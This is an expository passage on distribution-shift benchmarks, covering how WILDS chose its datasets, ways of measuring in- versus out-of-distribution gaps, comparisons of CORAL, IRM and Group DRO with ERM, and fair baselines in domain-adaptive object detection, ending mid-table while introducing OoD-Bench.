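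The poor accuracy in Africa shows up only when results are broken down by both region and time. Comparing regions within the training years reveals no problem there, and average accuracy over all regions falls only from 59.7% to 53.0% with time. A shortage of African training images can't be the whole explanation, since Oceania also has few and its accuracy held up much better. Koh and colleagues point to a different mix of buildings in Africa, with fewer recreational facilities and more single homes, and suggest that the continent may also have changed more over the period.

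The other datasets don't fit the categories neatly either. In CivilComments the groups overlap, because a comment can mention several identities or none. The test comments also come from articles that don't occur in training, so someone who treated articles as domains could call it a hybrid too. In Py150 the test repositories are new, but the "subpopulation" is a kind of token, not a source of data.

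None of the three categories shows whether the test breaks a shortcut that worked in training. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) object that WILDS has no explicit spurious correlations between domains and labels. Their example is FMoW, where the proportions of each land use differ between Africa and the other regions, but the test changes the year instead of reversing that association. The objection is fair for FMoW but fits CivilComments less well, because Koh and colleagues defined its 16 groups to expose models that treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity.

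### The candidates left out

Koh and colleagues describe several datasets that they tried and rejected, and the reasons differ more than the entry rule suggests.

One candidate was the New York police's stop-and-frisk records. The task was to predict, from what an officer could observe before a stop, whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Koh and colleagues set a threshold at which a simple model found 60% of the weapons and measured precision, the share of flagged people who were armed. Precision was 36.2% for white pedestrians and 13.5% for Black pedestrians. If the disparity had come from a mismatch between training and test data, a model trained only on Black pedestrians should have done better on them, but its precision was 13.1%. Koh and colleagues conclude that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. They also say they oppose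 the policy and any machine-learning version of it.

The protein-DNA data did show large drops. The task was to predict where two proteins bind along the genome in a cell type absent from training. With liver as the test tissue, average precision (a score for ranking true binding sites above other locations) for the protein MAX fell from 68.3 on the training cell types to 45.0. A model trained on liver itself reached only 57.6, so nearly half of the drop reflects the difficulty of the liver data. WILDS rejected this split mainly because testing on a single, very different tissue gave unreliable results. Random seeds that did better on the validation cell type tended to do worse on liver, which makes it nearly impossible to choose between methods. Testing on each cell type in turn didn't solve the problem. For the other protein, JUND, models trained on several cell types together did worse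 on those same types than models trained on each type separately. A new training method would probably not fix that, since the limit seems to lie in the network or the input features.

For driving scenes, Koh and colleagues used the BDD100K dataset and tested whether models could tell which of nine kinds of object appear in a picture. Accuracy was 87.1% on pictures with a mix of day and night like that in the training data, and 89.7% on pictures taken outside daytime. A model trained on pictures from New York lost only one point in California, from 87.9% to 86.9%. Other researchers had found clear losses under similar shifts when the task was to outline objects or draw boxes around them. Recognising a car from its tail lights is easier than locating its edges in the dark, so the harm a shift does depends on the task as well as the pictures.

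Koh and colleagues also split Amazon reviews by year and by product category. Models trained on reviews up to 2013 scored at most 1.1 points lower on later years than models trained on those years. The category splits hurt performance in some categories but hardly at all in others. Many of the splits they tried on Amazon and Yelp reviews, by user or by time, produced only modest drops.

The Amazon split by reviewer did enter WILDS, partly because of its metric. Average accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, from 74.7% on reviewers seen in training to 71.9% on new ones. WILDS instead uses the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which is lower than the accuracy for about 90% of reviewers. Likewise, the drop on iWildCam is 16.0 points in macro F1 but 4.1 in average accuracy. Both metrics have good practical reasons behind them, but a builder who used average accuracy throughout would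 have found fewer datasets with a large drop.

### What selection by outcome allows

Koh and colleagues wanted a test bed for training methods, and the entry rule suits that purpose. If a shift doesn't reduce ERM's performance, there is no loss for a better method to recover, and a shift that no model could handle would be equally uninformative. Closing the gap on the selected datasets is an achievement regardless of what the rejected datasets look like.

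Because of the same rule, WILDS can't be used to estimate how often real shifts do harm. If a researcher examines 100 shifts, finds large drops in ten and publishes only those ten, every published dataset shows a large drop, even though 90 of the shifts examined did not. Koh and colleagues describe rejected candidates, but only as examples, and they don't report how many candidates they considered in total.

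Someone who deploys a model rarely knows beforehand whether the next shift will be harmful, so it matters whether a method that helps under harmful shifts loses accuracy under harmless ones. Because WILDS selects its datasets by outcome, it contains few cases that could show this. On iWildCam, for example, CORAL scores slightly higher than ERM on new cameras (32.8 against 31.0) but lower on the training cameras (43.5 against 47.0).

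### Five ways to measure in-distribution performance

To apply the entry rule, Koh and colleagues needed an ID score to set against the OOD score. The usual choice is to test the same model on spare data from the training domains. This mixes two effects. Write $a(P \to Q)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on distribution P and tested on Q. Adding and subtracting $a(\text{test} \to \text{test})$ divides the usual gap into two parts:

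$$a(\text{train} \to \text{train}) - a(\text{train} \to \text{test}) = \big[a(\text{train} \to \text{train}) - a(\text{test} \to \text{test})\big] + \big[a(\text{test} \to \text{test}) - a(\text{train} \to \text{test})\big]$$

The first bracket measures how much harder the test distribution is for a model trained on it. The second holds the test data fixed and changes only the training data, so it isolates the cost of the shift. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to evaluate both models on the test distribution, but they often lack the data for it. They distinguish five comparisons:

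- Test-to-test: train a second model on separate data from the test distribution and compare the two models on the same test set. This gives the second bracket directly. It needs about as much labelled test-domain data as there is training data, and none of the ten datasets has that much.
- Mixed-to-test: replace part of the training set with data from the test distribution and evaluate on the rest of the test data. This needs less data, but the model has to fit both distributions at once, so it can understate what a specialised model would reach.
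- Train-to-train: evaluate on new examples from the training domains. This is reasonable when many domains fall at random into training and test, as with camera traps and code repositories, because neither side should then be harder.
- Average: when the OOD score is that of the worst group, use the average over the data as the ID score.
- Random split: shuffle all the data and split it again. Koh and colleagues use this for molecules, to match earlier work. Many molecules in the shuffled test set still have a scaffold that doesn't occur in training, so the comparison probably understates the gap.

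The choice of comparison can make the gap larger or smaller. On FMoW the train-to-train gap is 26.0 points and the mixed-to-test gap is 16.3, so the usual train-to-train comparison overstates the drop caused by the shift. On RxRx1 the train-to-train gap is 6.0 points and the mixed-to-test gap is 9.9, so the usual comparison understates the drop. The RxRx1 test batches contain slightly more of the cell type on which the model does best, which offsets part of the drop.

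The 26-point gap in worst-region accuracy on FMoW compares different regions. Within the training years, the worst region is usually Europe or Asia, with about 58% accuracy, while in later years it is Africa. Accuracy in Africa itself fell by 36.8 points.

### Why the gaps can't be ranked

These are ERM's results on nine of the datasets. GlobalWheat, a detection task, is omitted.

| Dataset | OOD metric | ID comparison | ID | OOD | Gap |
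|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | macro F1 | train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | average accuracy | train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | average accuracy | mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | average precision | random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| CivilComments | worst-group accuracy | average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | worst-region accuracy | mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
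| PovertyMap | lower of urban and rural correlation | mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | accuracy for 10th-percentile reviewer | average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | accuracy on class and method names | train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

The gaps in the last column measure different quantities, even where the units match, so they don't rank the shifts by how damaging they are. CivilComments has the largest gap, but its two scores come from the same model on the same test set. The 92.2% is the average accuracy over all test comments, and the 56.0% is the accuracy on the worst of the 16 groups. Camelyon17's 22.9-point gap compares scores on patches from different hospitals, and RxRx1's 9.9-point gap compares two models on the same batches.

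A gap between average and worst-group accuracy can also appear without any distribution shift. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 comments drawn from the same distribution as its training data. It labels 95% of the 900 plain comments correctly. The other 100 are sarcastic, and the people who labelled them disagreed so often that no model could match more than 60% of their labels. If the model reaches that limit, its average accuracy is 91.5%, which is 31.5 points higher than its accuracy on the sarcastic comments. Training on more sarcastic comments would not reduce this gap.

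In Amazon, chance alone can produce part of such a gap. Each reviewer in the test set has only 75 reviews, so some would score badly by chance even if the model were equally accurate on everyone. Koh and colleagues calculated that the 10th-percentile reviewer would then be at 65.4%, which is 6.5 points below the average. The actual figure is much lower, at 53.8%, so the model's accuracy does differ between reviewers. But most of the gap also appears among reviewers whose other reviews were in the training set. Their average is 74.7% and their 10th percentile is 57.3%, a gap of 17.4 points compared with 18.1 for new reviewers.

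Koh and colleagues acknowledge that some groups in CivilComments and Amazon may be harder to predict. Training on the worst-served group alone would settle this, as it did for the stop-and-frisk records, but the groups in these two datasets are too small. The entry rule was therefore stricter for stop-and-frisk. Its disparity would probably have counted as a large drop if Koh and colleagues had compared only average performance with performance on the worst group.

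### Three methods against ERM

Koh and colleagues then trained CORAL, IRM and Group DRO on the same datasets. These are the OOD scores, with the metrics of the previous table:

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
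| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

In 23 of the 27 comparisons the specialised method scores below ERM, although several differences are within the variation between runs. Three of the four exceptions are on CivilComments, where Group DRO gains 14 points.

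Most of that gain is possible without Group DRO. Toxic comments are a minority in the training data, and ERM does worst on toxic comments that mention certain identities. When Koh and colleagues sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, without using any information about identities, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.2%. That is less than one point below Group DRO's score, which has a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Average accuracy fell modestly, from 92.2% to 89.8%.

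The gains of CORAL and IRM on CivilComments come entirely from sampling. Both methods sample training comments equally from four groups, defined by toxicity and by whether a comment mentions Black identity. This sampling alone gives 66.2%. Adding CORAL's penalty gives 65.6% and adding IRM's gives 66.3%, so neither penalty has a visible effect. Without the result for sampling alone, the table would seem to show that learning invariant features works on this dataset.

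The losses elsewhere should also be interpreted with some caution. Koh and colleagues generally tuned the learning rate and other settings for ERM and reused them for the other methods, whereas DomainBed gave every method its own search. They left Group DRO's own setting at its default, and tried three penalty weights for CORAL and four for IRM. On most WILDS datasets they selected the smallest weight they had tried, which suggests that an even smaller one might have brought the method closer to ERM. The three methods also sample every domain equally, whereas ERM samples domains in proportion to their size, so a comparison with ERM changes both the training objective and the sampling. On iWildCam, equal sampling gives a camera with a handful of photos as much influence as one with thousands.

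The failure is easier to diagnose on the molecules, where CORAL and IRM reached an average precision of only 20.0 and 15.9 on the training data, compared with 36.1 for ERM. They had not learned the task well enough for generalisation to be the main problem, and the tiny domains are a likely cause. The table is good evidence that these methods do not improve on ERM when applied with little tuning, but weaker evidence about what they could do on datasets suited to them.

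### Validating on domains outside the training set

WILDS tunes models on data from domains outside the training set, whereas Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found in DomainBed that validating on the training domains worked better. Koh and colleagues compared the two policies for ERM on six datasets. OOD validation gave higher test scores on Camelyon17 (70.3% against 65.8%), iWildCam (31.0 against 29.8) and FMoW (32.8% against 31.9%). The two policies gave the same scores on PovertyMap, Amazon and Py150.

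These gains are small relative to the noise. Even on Camelyon17, with ten runs per policy, the difference is less than twice its standard error. Koh and colleagues describe the performance as comparable or higher, which is a fair summary.

The WILDS paper suggests that the disagreement with DomainBed may come from the number of domains. When a dataset has many similar cameras, results on one unseen group of cameras are a good guide to results on the next, but when it has only four drawing styles, the style held out for validation may have little in common with the test style. WILDS also validates the same network that it tests, while DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out rule validates separate networks trained on fewer domains.

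The WILDS comparison doesn't account for the training data lost to OOD validation. It keeps the validation domains out of training under both policies, so the classifier never trains on the fourth hospital's patches. A user who validated on the training domains could add that hospital to the training set. With only four hospitals available, this might help more than choosing a better checkpoint, but the experiment doesn't test it.

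The validation policy also changes the size of the gap. When Koh and colleagues tuned the Camelyon17 model on the training hospitals, its ID accuracy rose from 93.2% to 98.7% while its accuracy on the fifth hospital fell to 65.8%. The gap grew from 22.9 to 32.9 points, although the slides and architecture were the same. An OOD validation score also doesn't predict the level of the test score. ERM has a macro F1 of 37.4 on iWildCam's validation cameras and 31.0 on its test cameras, while on RxRx1 its accuracy is lower on the validation batches (19.4%) than on the test batches (29.9%).

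### Later use of the benchmark

Koh and colleagues planned one leaderboard for training methods that use the default networks and no outside data, and another for entries that change the network or add pretraining data. They also described settings in which methods may use unlabelled examples from the test domain, and a 2022 extension of WILDS supplied unlabelled data for this.

Chi, Gu and colleagues (2024) combine these possibilities in *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation*. They start from the fixed features of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text from the web. Their system uses a few unlabelled images from each new domain to compute a "prompt". This is a set of vectors that adjusts the features, and the system applies it to all further images from that domain. They report better results than earlier work on five benchmarks, including WILDS.

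A gain of this kind isn't directly comparable with the results in the 2021 table. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO used networks with ordinary pretraining or none, and were trained without any data from the test domain. Chi and colleagues use much broader pretraining and a small sample of the test domain as well as a new method, so a fair baseline would use the same pretraining and sample without the new method. The rule for including datasets also depends on the model, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets on which the standard networks of 2021 performed worse out of distribution. A network with different pretraining may lose less on some of these datasets, and perhaps more on datasets that they rejected.

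## Object detection: comparing methods built for classification

GlobalWheat, which is missing from the tables above, is the only one of the ten WILDS datasets that requires a model to locate objects. Koh and colleagues left two cells of its row empty because it is not obvious how to apply CORAL and IRM to a detector. Methods designed for detection avoid this problem, but many comparisons among them used reference models that were too weak.

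### Boxes, confidences and overlap

A classifier returns one label per image, while a detector returns a list whose length varies from image to image. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* writes the output for an image x as

$$f(x) = \{(b_i, c_i, s_i)\}_{i=1}^{N(x)},$$

where $b_i$ is a box, $c_i$ the class of the object in it, $s_i$ a confidence score and $N(x)$ the number of detections.

A predicted box rarely matches the annotator's box exactly, so a benchmark needs a rule for when to count a prediction as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, their IoU is 0.5. Many benchmarks count a predicted box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5 and no other prediction has already been matched to the same object.

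AP50, average precision at this threshold, also depends on the confidences. All detections in the test set are ranked from highest to lowest confidence. At each step down the ranking, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all objects found so far. AP50 is the area under the curve of precision against recall, usually averaged over classes when there are several (mAP). For example, a test set might have two objects and three predicted boxes, with the highest- and lowest-confidence boxes correct. Precision is 1 when recall reaches one half and 2/3 when recall reaches 1, so AP50 is 0.83. If the wrong box had the highest confidence, AP50 would be lower even though the boxes are the same, so a shift can reduce AP50 by changing only the confidences.

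Whether a shift seems harmful can depend on the overlap threshold. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for finding landmines from drones and ground vehicles, compared many detectors under ID and OOD conditions. The score of one detector, RF-DETR-L, fell from 0.880 to 0.799 at the 0.5 threshold, but its average over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 fell only from 0.631 to 0.623.

GlobalWheat uses a simpler score than AP50. The accuracy for one image is

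$$\frac{TP}{TP + FN + FP},$$

where TP counts the wheat heads found at an IoU above 0.5, FN the heads missed and FP the boxes that match no head. A detector that draws 38 boxes on an image with 40 heads and gets 30 of them right scores 30/48, or 62.5%. This measure comes from earlier competitions on the same data. *Global Wheat Head Dataset 2021* (2021) explains that the metrics common for large detection datasets worked less well where annotators were unsure about some heads. Koh and colleagues kept the threshold at a permissive 0.5 because stems and bristles blur the outline of a wheat head.

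### Two stages and many feature vectors

Most of the experiments below use Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector. A backbone network, often ResNet-50, turns the image into a map of features with a vector for each position. The first stage takes a fixed set of "anchor" boxes and predicts whether each contains an object and how to adjust its edges. The best candidates become region proposals. The second stage uses the features inside each proposal to predict a class and adjust the edges again.

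Training adds up four losses, two for each stage. It computes them on a sample of boxes because most boxes contain only background. By default, the sample has 256 boxes in the first stage, half of them with objects, and 512 in the second, a quarter with objects (Kay, Haucke and colleagues, 2024, *Align and Distill*).

CORAL compares the mean and covariance of feature vectors between domains. A classifier produces one such vector per image, but Faster R-CNN produces many, so using CORAL there requires choosing which vectors to compare. Averaging the feature map gives one vector per image, but that vector may mostly reflect soil and leaves. Taking one vector per proposal keeps the objects separate, but the network generates the proposals, so they change during training. The mix of objects and background can also differ between domains, because an image with few wheat heads can't fill the quarter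 of the sample reserved for objects. Matching the statistics could then make the features of wheat in one domain more like those of background in another. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* warns that aligning whole images often makes foreground and background features more alike, which reduces recall and makes box placement less accurate.

It is not obvious how to apply IRM to Faster R-CNN, because IRM's penalty depends on the slope of each domain's loss at a fixed classifier, and Faster R-CNN has four losses and no single classifier. IRM can still be adapted to detection. Seemakurthy, Bosilj and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalisation for Object Detection*, mention earlier work that used it with YOLO, a one-stage detector. Group DRO is easier to adapt because it needs only one total loss per domain.

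Kay and colleagues tested both places to align features, using a small network that tries to tell source from target while the detector learns to prevent it. These are their AP50 scores on three tasks:

| Where the alignment acts | Clear to foggy streets | Video game to real streets | Fish in a new river channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 51.9 | 70.8 | 65.8 |
| Whole image | 55.8 | 71.8 | 65.2 |
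| Each proposal | 54.3 | 73.3 | 66.0 |
| Both | 54.9 | 71.5 | 66.9 |

A different method performs best on each task, and whole-image alignment improves results on two tasks but slightly worsens them on the third. A benchmark that tested only one version of alignment would therefore not support conclusions about alignment in general.

*Towards Domain Generalization in Object Detection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) added three classification methods to Faster R-CNN, chosen because they need no domain labels and are not closely tied to classification. JiGen adds jigsaw puzzles as a second task, RSC discards the features that dominate in training, and StableNet weights the training images to make features less correlated. The paper used four driving datasets, holding out each in turn for testing and training on the other three. Plain Faster R-CNN had a mean mAP of 40.3%, compared with 40.1%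 with JiGen, 38.7% with RSC and 39.9% with StableNet.

Zhang and colleagues suspect the two-stage training and the small batches of 16 images. They also argue that one weight per image is too coarse when an image yields many proposals. Their method, RAPT, weights the proposals instead and reaches 41.4%. This supports their argument, but RAPT also clusters the proposals first, so weighting proposals instead of images is not its only difference from StableNet.

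### Wheat in Europe, Australia and North America

GlobalWheat contains 6,515 overhead photographs from 16 research institutes in 12 countries, with boxes around 275,187 wheat heads. Each domain is an acquisition session, a set of photographs taken at one place and time with one sensor. Koh and colleagues took the data from a 2021 competition and rearranged the sessions by continent. The detector is trained on 18 sessions in Europe, tuned on seven in Asia and one in Sudan, and tested on 11 in Australia and 10 in North America.

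The final score averages accuracy within each session and then across the 21 test sessions, so each image in a small session has a lot of influence. One Australian session has 16 images, most of them without any wheat. An image without wheat scores 100% if the detector draws no boxes and 0% if it draws any. A single stray box on one of these images therefore lowers the score for the whole dataset by 0.3 percentage points.

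ERM scored 77.1% on new images from the European sessions and 51.2% on the test sessions. Koh and colleagues did not treat this 25.9-point gap as a measure of the shift's effect, because wheat heads are harder to tell apart when they grow close together. If the wheat in the test regions were denser, even a detector trained there would score below 77.1%.

They therefore moved a random half of each test session into training, in place of European images, and tested on the other half. This detector scored 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for the original ERM detector on the same half, so the gap shrinks to 13.7 points. ERM therefore has two OOD accuracy scores, 51.2% on all 1,434 test images and 49.6% on the 720 left for the controlled comparison.

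Density is a good example of what the control guards against, but it probably does not explain much of the gap here. From the published counts, the training images have 45 wheat heads on average and the test images 47. The two sessions with the lowest OOD accuracy, 16.0% and 17.9%, both come from Maricopa in the United States and have only 12 and 23 heads per image. Koh and colleagues attribute their difficulty to strong contrast and to heads hidden under leaves. (Heads per image is a rough measure of density, since the area in the picture can vary.)

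The gap also varies widely between places. Accuracy on the four Kansas sessions rises from about 51% to 72% when half of their images are used for training, so these fields are not especially hard once the detector has trained on them. The Maricopa sessions improve too, but only to 34.7% and 48.9%. In Saskatchewan the extra data make almost no difference (77.1% and 78.3%).

Zhang and colleagues built a distribution shift from crowd density, sorting pedestrian datasets by the number of people per image and classing those with more than ten as dense. When they trained on sparse datasets and tested on the dense EuroCity Persons, CrowdDet, a detector designed for crowds, had a miss rate of 21.1% on reasonably visible pedestrians, compared with 24.9% for Faster R-CNN. When they trained on dense datasets and tested on the sparse CityPersons, Faster R-CNN was slightly better, at 22.1% compared with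 23.4%.

The builders partly choose what to call the shift. In two of their tests, one for density and one for context, the training data includes CrowdHuman and the test data is Caltech. CrowdHuman is dense and has no traffic scenes, while Caltech is sparse and was filmed from a car. Because the datasets differ in both density and context, a drop in performance between them cannot be attributed to either.

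### Two empty cells

On the full wheat test set, Group DRO scored 47.9% against ERM's 51.2%. The standard deviations over three runs were 2.0 and 1.8 points, so Group DRO is probably worse, but the evidence is weak. The metric also puts Group DRO at a disadvantage. Koh and colleagues average the scores across sessions instead of using the worst one because some sessions are harder than others, but Group DRO gives the most weight to the sessions with the highest loss, even if little improvement is possible there.

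For CORAL and IRM the table has dashes. The paper's description of the set-up says that all three methods ran on each dataset, but the results fill only 28 of the 30 cells. What someone can claim about "all ten datasets" therefore depends on the method:

- ERM loses performance out of distribution on all ten.
- Group DRO improves on ERM on one of ten.
- CORAL and IRM have results on nine, none of which involves detection.

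An average over the filled cells would compare CORAL on nine tasks with Group DRO on ten. Filling the gaps with ERM's score would assume that users fall back on ordinary training whenever a method doesn't apply. That may be sensible in practice, but it would credit CORAL for a detector trained without it. The gaps are also not random, since they occur on the one task where the method lacks an agreed definition. It seems best to limit the claim to the nine tasks and state the reason.

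Success in classification would not have reliably predicted the missing results anyway. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added unlabelled data to eight WILDS datasets, including 8,997 wheat images from the test domains and 42,445 from 53 further sessions. The methods they tried clearly succeeded only on two classification tasks, tumour patches and satellite images of land use, and failed on wheat detection.

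### Later methods on the same wheat

Seemakurthy and colleagues designed a method for detectors and tested it on the WILDS wheat split. The method aligns features for the whole image and for each box, and adds terms that make the link between features and classes consistent across domains. Plain Faster R-CNN scored 53.73% and the full method 54.92%. They do not report variation between runs, and the 1.2-point gain is smaller than the 1.8-point standard deviation that Koh and colleagues found for ERM. The 54.92% is also not comparable with the 51.2% in WILDS, because the two papers trained Faster R-CNN with different settings.

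Their partial versions are more informative, because one that looked modestly successful on wheat did far worse than plain Faster R-CNN on driving images. This version, which aligned at both levels but left out the class terms, gained 0.75 points on wheat. When they trained it on the game images of Sim10k and the street scenes of Cityscapes and tested it on another driving dataset, BDD100K, it scored 35.76%, against 50.52% for plain Faster R-CNN and 52.02% for the full method.

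Results from other work on this data are hard to compare directly. *Domain penalisation for improved Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2024) gives each training domain its own weight and follows the WILDS protocol closely, with the same splits, the average over domains, and three seeds. It reports improvements for two detectors, Faster R-CNN and FCOS. *FoMo4Wheat* (2025), a study of networks pretrained for crop images, also evaluates on the Global Wheat data, but it uses AP50 and a frozen backbone. It also tests whether detectors trained on ground-level images still work on drone images, using 220 of them from two sites.

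### Reference models in domain adaptive detection

In domain adaptation, unlike domain generalisation, the training data include unlabelled images from the test domain. Researchers call the labelled training domain the source and the test domain the target.

Adaptation methods are compared with two reference models. A source-only model trains on the labelled source images and uses no target data, which makes it the counterpart of ERM. An oracle, in this setting, trains on labelled target images. The performance gap between the two is supposed to show how much adaptation could improve results.

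Published results made adaptation look very effective. One common test uses Cityscapes, photographs of city streets, for training and Foggy Cityscapes, the same scenes with artificial fog, for testing. Adaptive Teacher (AT) had a published AP50 of 50.9 on this test. It seemed to have more than doubled the source-only model's score of 23.5 and beaten the oracle, a detector trained with labels for the foggy images, which scored 42.7.

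AT is a self-training method. A "teacher" network labels the target images and a "student" network learns from those labels, while the teacher's weights are kept as a running average of the student's. AT also uses strong image augmentation, such as changing colours and erasing patches. Augmentation and weight averaging do not need target data, but the source-only models and oracles in earlier work lacked them. Kay and colleagues therefore propose giving these reference models every component that can run without target images. On the fog test, this raised the source-only model's score by 7.2 points and the oracle's by 2.6.

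They then reran the methods with one detection library, one image size and one backbone. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, AT scored 61.0 and the source-only model 51.9. With further pretraining on COCO, a large detection dataset, the scores were 63.3 and 59.1. AT scored higher than its published version, but its lead over the source-only model fell from 27.4 points to 9.1 and then to 4.2.

A single source-only model cannot exactly match the training recipe of every method. SADA aligns features without self-training or weight averaging, and a source-only model trained with its recipe is weaker than the shared one. Comparing SADA with the shared model therefore slightly understates the gain from adaptation, but it is still the right comparison for a user who wants to know whether SADA beats the best detector available without target data.

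### Five methods under the same conditions

The other two tests are quite different from the fog test. In one, a detector learns to find cars in Sim10k, 10,000 images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and is tested on Cityscapes. The other uses CFC-DAOD, a new dataset of salmon in sonar video. It extends the Caltech Fish Counting dataset, a domain generalisation benchmark that had a test set from a location called Channel but no training images from there. Kay and colleagues added 29,000 frames with 168,000 boxes from Channel, so that adaptation methods could use the frames and an oracle could also use the labels.

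These are the AP50 scores with a ResNet-50 backbone and COCO pretraining. ALDI++ is Kay and colleagues' own method, a form of self-training without feature alignment.

| Method | Cityscapes to Foggy Cityscapes | Sim10k to Cityscapes | Fish, Kenai to Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 59.1 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| UMT | 61.4 | 58.7 | 61.2 |
| SADA | 54.2 | 71.8 | 58.9 |
| PT | 59.2 | 70.6 | 69.0 |
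| MIC | 61.7 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
| AT | 63.3 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| ALDI++ | 66.8 | 78.2 | 76.1 |
| Oracle | 67.2 | 86.1 | 73.8 |

The five earlier methods score below the source-only model in eight of their 15 results, including all five on Sim10k. The Sim10k finding depends on the pretraining. With ImageNet pretraining alone, the source-only model scores 61.4 on Sim10k, while PT and MIC both score 64.3.

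Kay and colleagues conclude that none of the earlier methods outperforms a fair oracle. Their table supports this for the two driving tests but not for the fish test, where MIC scores 75.5 and the oracle 73.8. The 73.8 may be an error, because elsewhere the paper reports that ALDI++ scores 0.9 points below the fish oracle, which would put that oracle at about 77. With ImageNet pretraining, the fish oracle scores 77.1, well above MIC's 71.9.

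An adaptation method can outperform an oracle because the oracle trains only on target images, while the adaptation method can also learn from a large labelled source dataset. With ImageNet pretraining, ALDI++ beats the oracle by 1.5 points on the fog test.

The paper also reports some of its gains inconsistently. On the fish data, the advantage over the next-best method is 0.6 points in the abstract and 2.0 in the introduction, and the table supports 0.6. On Sim10k, the gain is 5.7 points in the text and 5.1 in the table. Neither discrepancy changes the order of the methods, but ALDI++ and MIC are nearly tied on the fish data.

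The ranking of the five earlier methods changes with the dataset. AT leads on the fog test, and MIC leads on the other two datasets. UMT is third on the fog test and last on Sim10k. It translates images from one domain into the style of the other, and Kay and colleagues link its uneven results to how hard that translation is on each dataset.

The backbone also affects the results. With VitDet, a newer backbone based on a vision transformer, MIC scores 70.6 on the fog test and AT scores 66.6, which reverses their order. The source-only model reaches 68.1 with VitDet, higher than the oracle or any adaptation method with ResNet-50.

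The comparison between AT and MIC shows that a published margin can depend on the test labels and the backbone. AT's published score on the fog test was 3.3 points higher than MIC's, but the two papers had used different test labels. With the same labels, the original MIC model scored higher. Kay and colleagues then ran both methods in one framework with the older VGG-16 backbone, and AT was clearly better again. AT's lead shrank with ResNet-50, and MIC scored higher with VitDet.

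Kay and colleagues, like earlier researchers in this area, chose models and settings using labelled target images, which an adaptation method is not supposed to have. This gives all these results another advantage over real use. The rules for CFC-DAOD even allow selection on the test images themselves, for comparability with earlier work. Kay and colleagues therefore describe their scores as an upper bound.

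### What a fair comparison would need

To compare a method across classification and detection, researchers would first have to define how it works in a detector. For CORAL, they would have to say whether it aligns the features of whole images, of proposals, or of both. Each version would need the same tuning effort as ERM. Researchers would have to choose between versions using the training domains or a separate validation domain, because choosing by test results would favour the method with the most versions. The ERM detector would need the same backbone, pretraining, augmentation and weight averaging as the detectors it is compared with.

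The scores also need a common scale, because a point of AP50 is not equivalent to a point of accuracy. One option is to divide a method's gain over ERM by the gap between ERM and an oracle, a model trained on labelled test-domain data. In WILDS, Group DRO scores 3.3 points below ERM on wheat, where the gap is 13.7 points, and 1.5 points below ERM on satellite images of land use, where the gap is 16.3. These losses are about 24% of the gap in the detection task and 9% in the classification task. The percentages depend on the oracle's score. MIC's gain on the fish is 124% of the gap if the oracle scores 73.8, but about 85% if it scores 77.

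A single detection score also combines abilities that a classifier doesn't need. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* recommends measuring the stages separately: the share of objects that receive a proposal, the accuracy of the class labels when the detector is given the true boxes, the error in the position of correct boxes, and the reliability of the confidence scores. Accuracy on true boxes is the closest counterpart to a classification score. If CORAL raised it but caused the first stage to miss more objects, the method would have worked as it does in a classifier and still produced a worse detector. The second stage cannot recover an object that has no proposal.

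## OoD-Bench: measuring which kind of shift a dataset contains

In the comparisons so far, a method that helped on one dataset often hurt performance on another. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, suggest that this happens because the datasets contain different kinds of shift. Researchers in domain generalisation mostly tested their methods on datasets like PACS, where the test images look unlike the training images. Researchers interested in causal features used datasets like Colored MNIST, where the colours are familiar but their link to the label changes. Each group reported progress on its own datasets. To compare all these datasets on the same terms, Ye and colleagues measured the shift in each instead of relying on how it was usually described.

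### The two formulas

Some features of an image determine its label, as an animal's shape determines its species. Others, such as the background, do not. Let z be a feature that does not determine the label, and let p(z) and q(z) be its probabilities in the training and test data. Ye and colleagues define diversity shift and correlation shift as

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{S} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

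$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

where S contains the features that occur in only one of the two datasets and T those that occur in both. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either dataset.

Suppose a classifier has to recognise cows, and the photographs have three backgrounds:

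| Background | Share of training images | Share of test images | Chance of "cow" in training | Chance of "cow" in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
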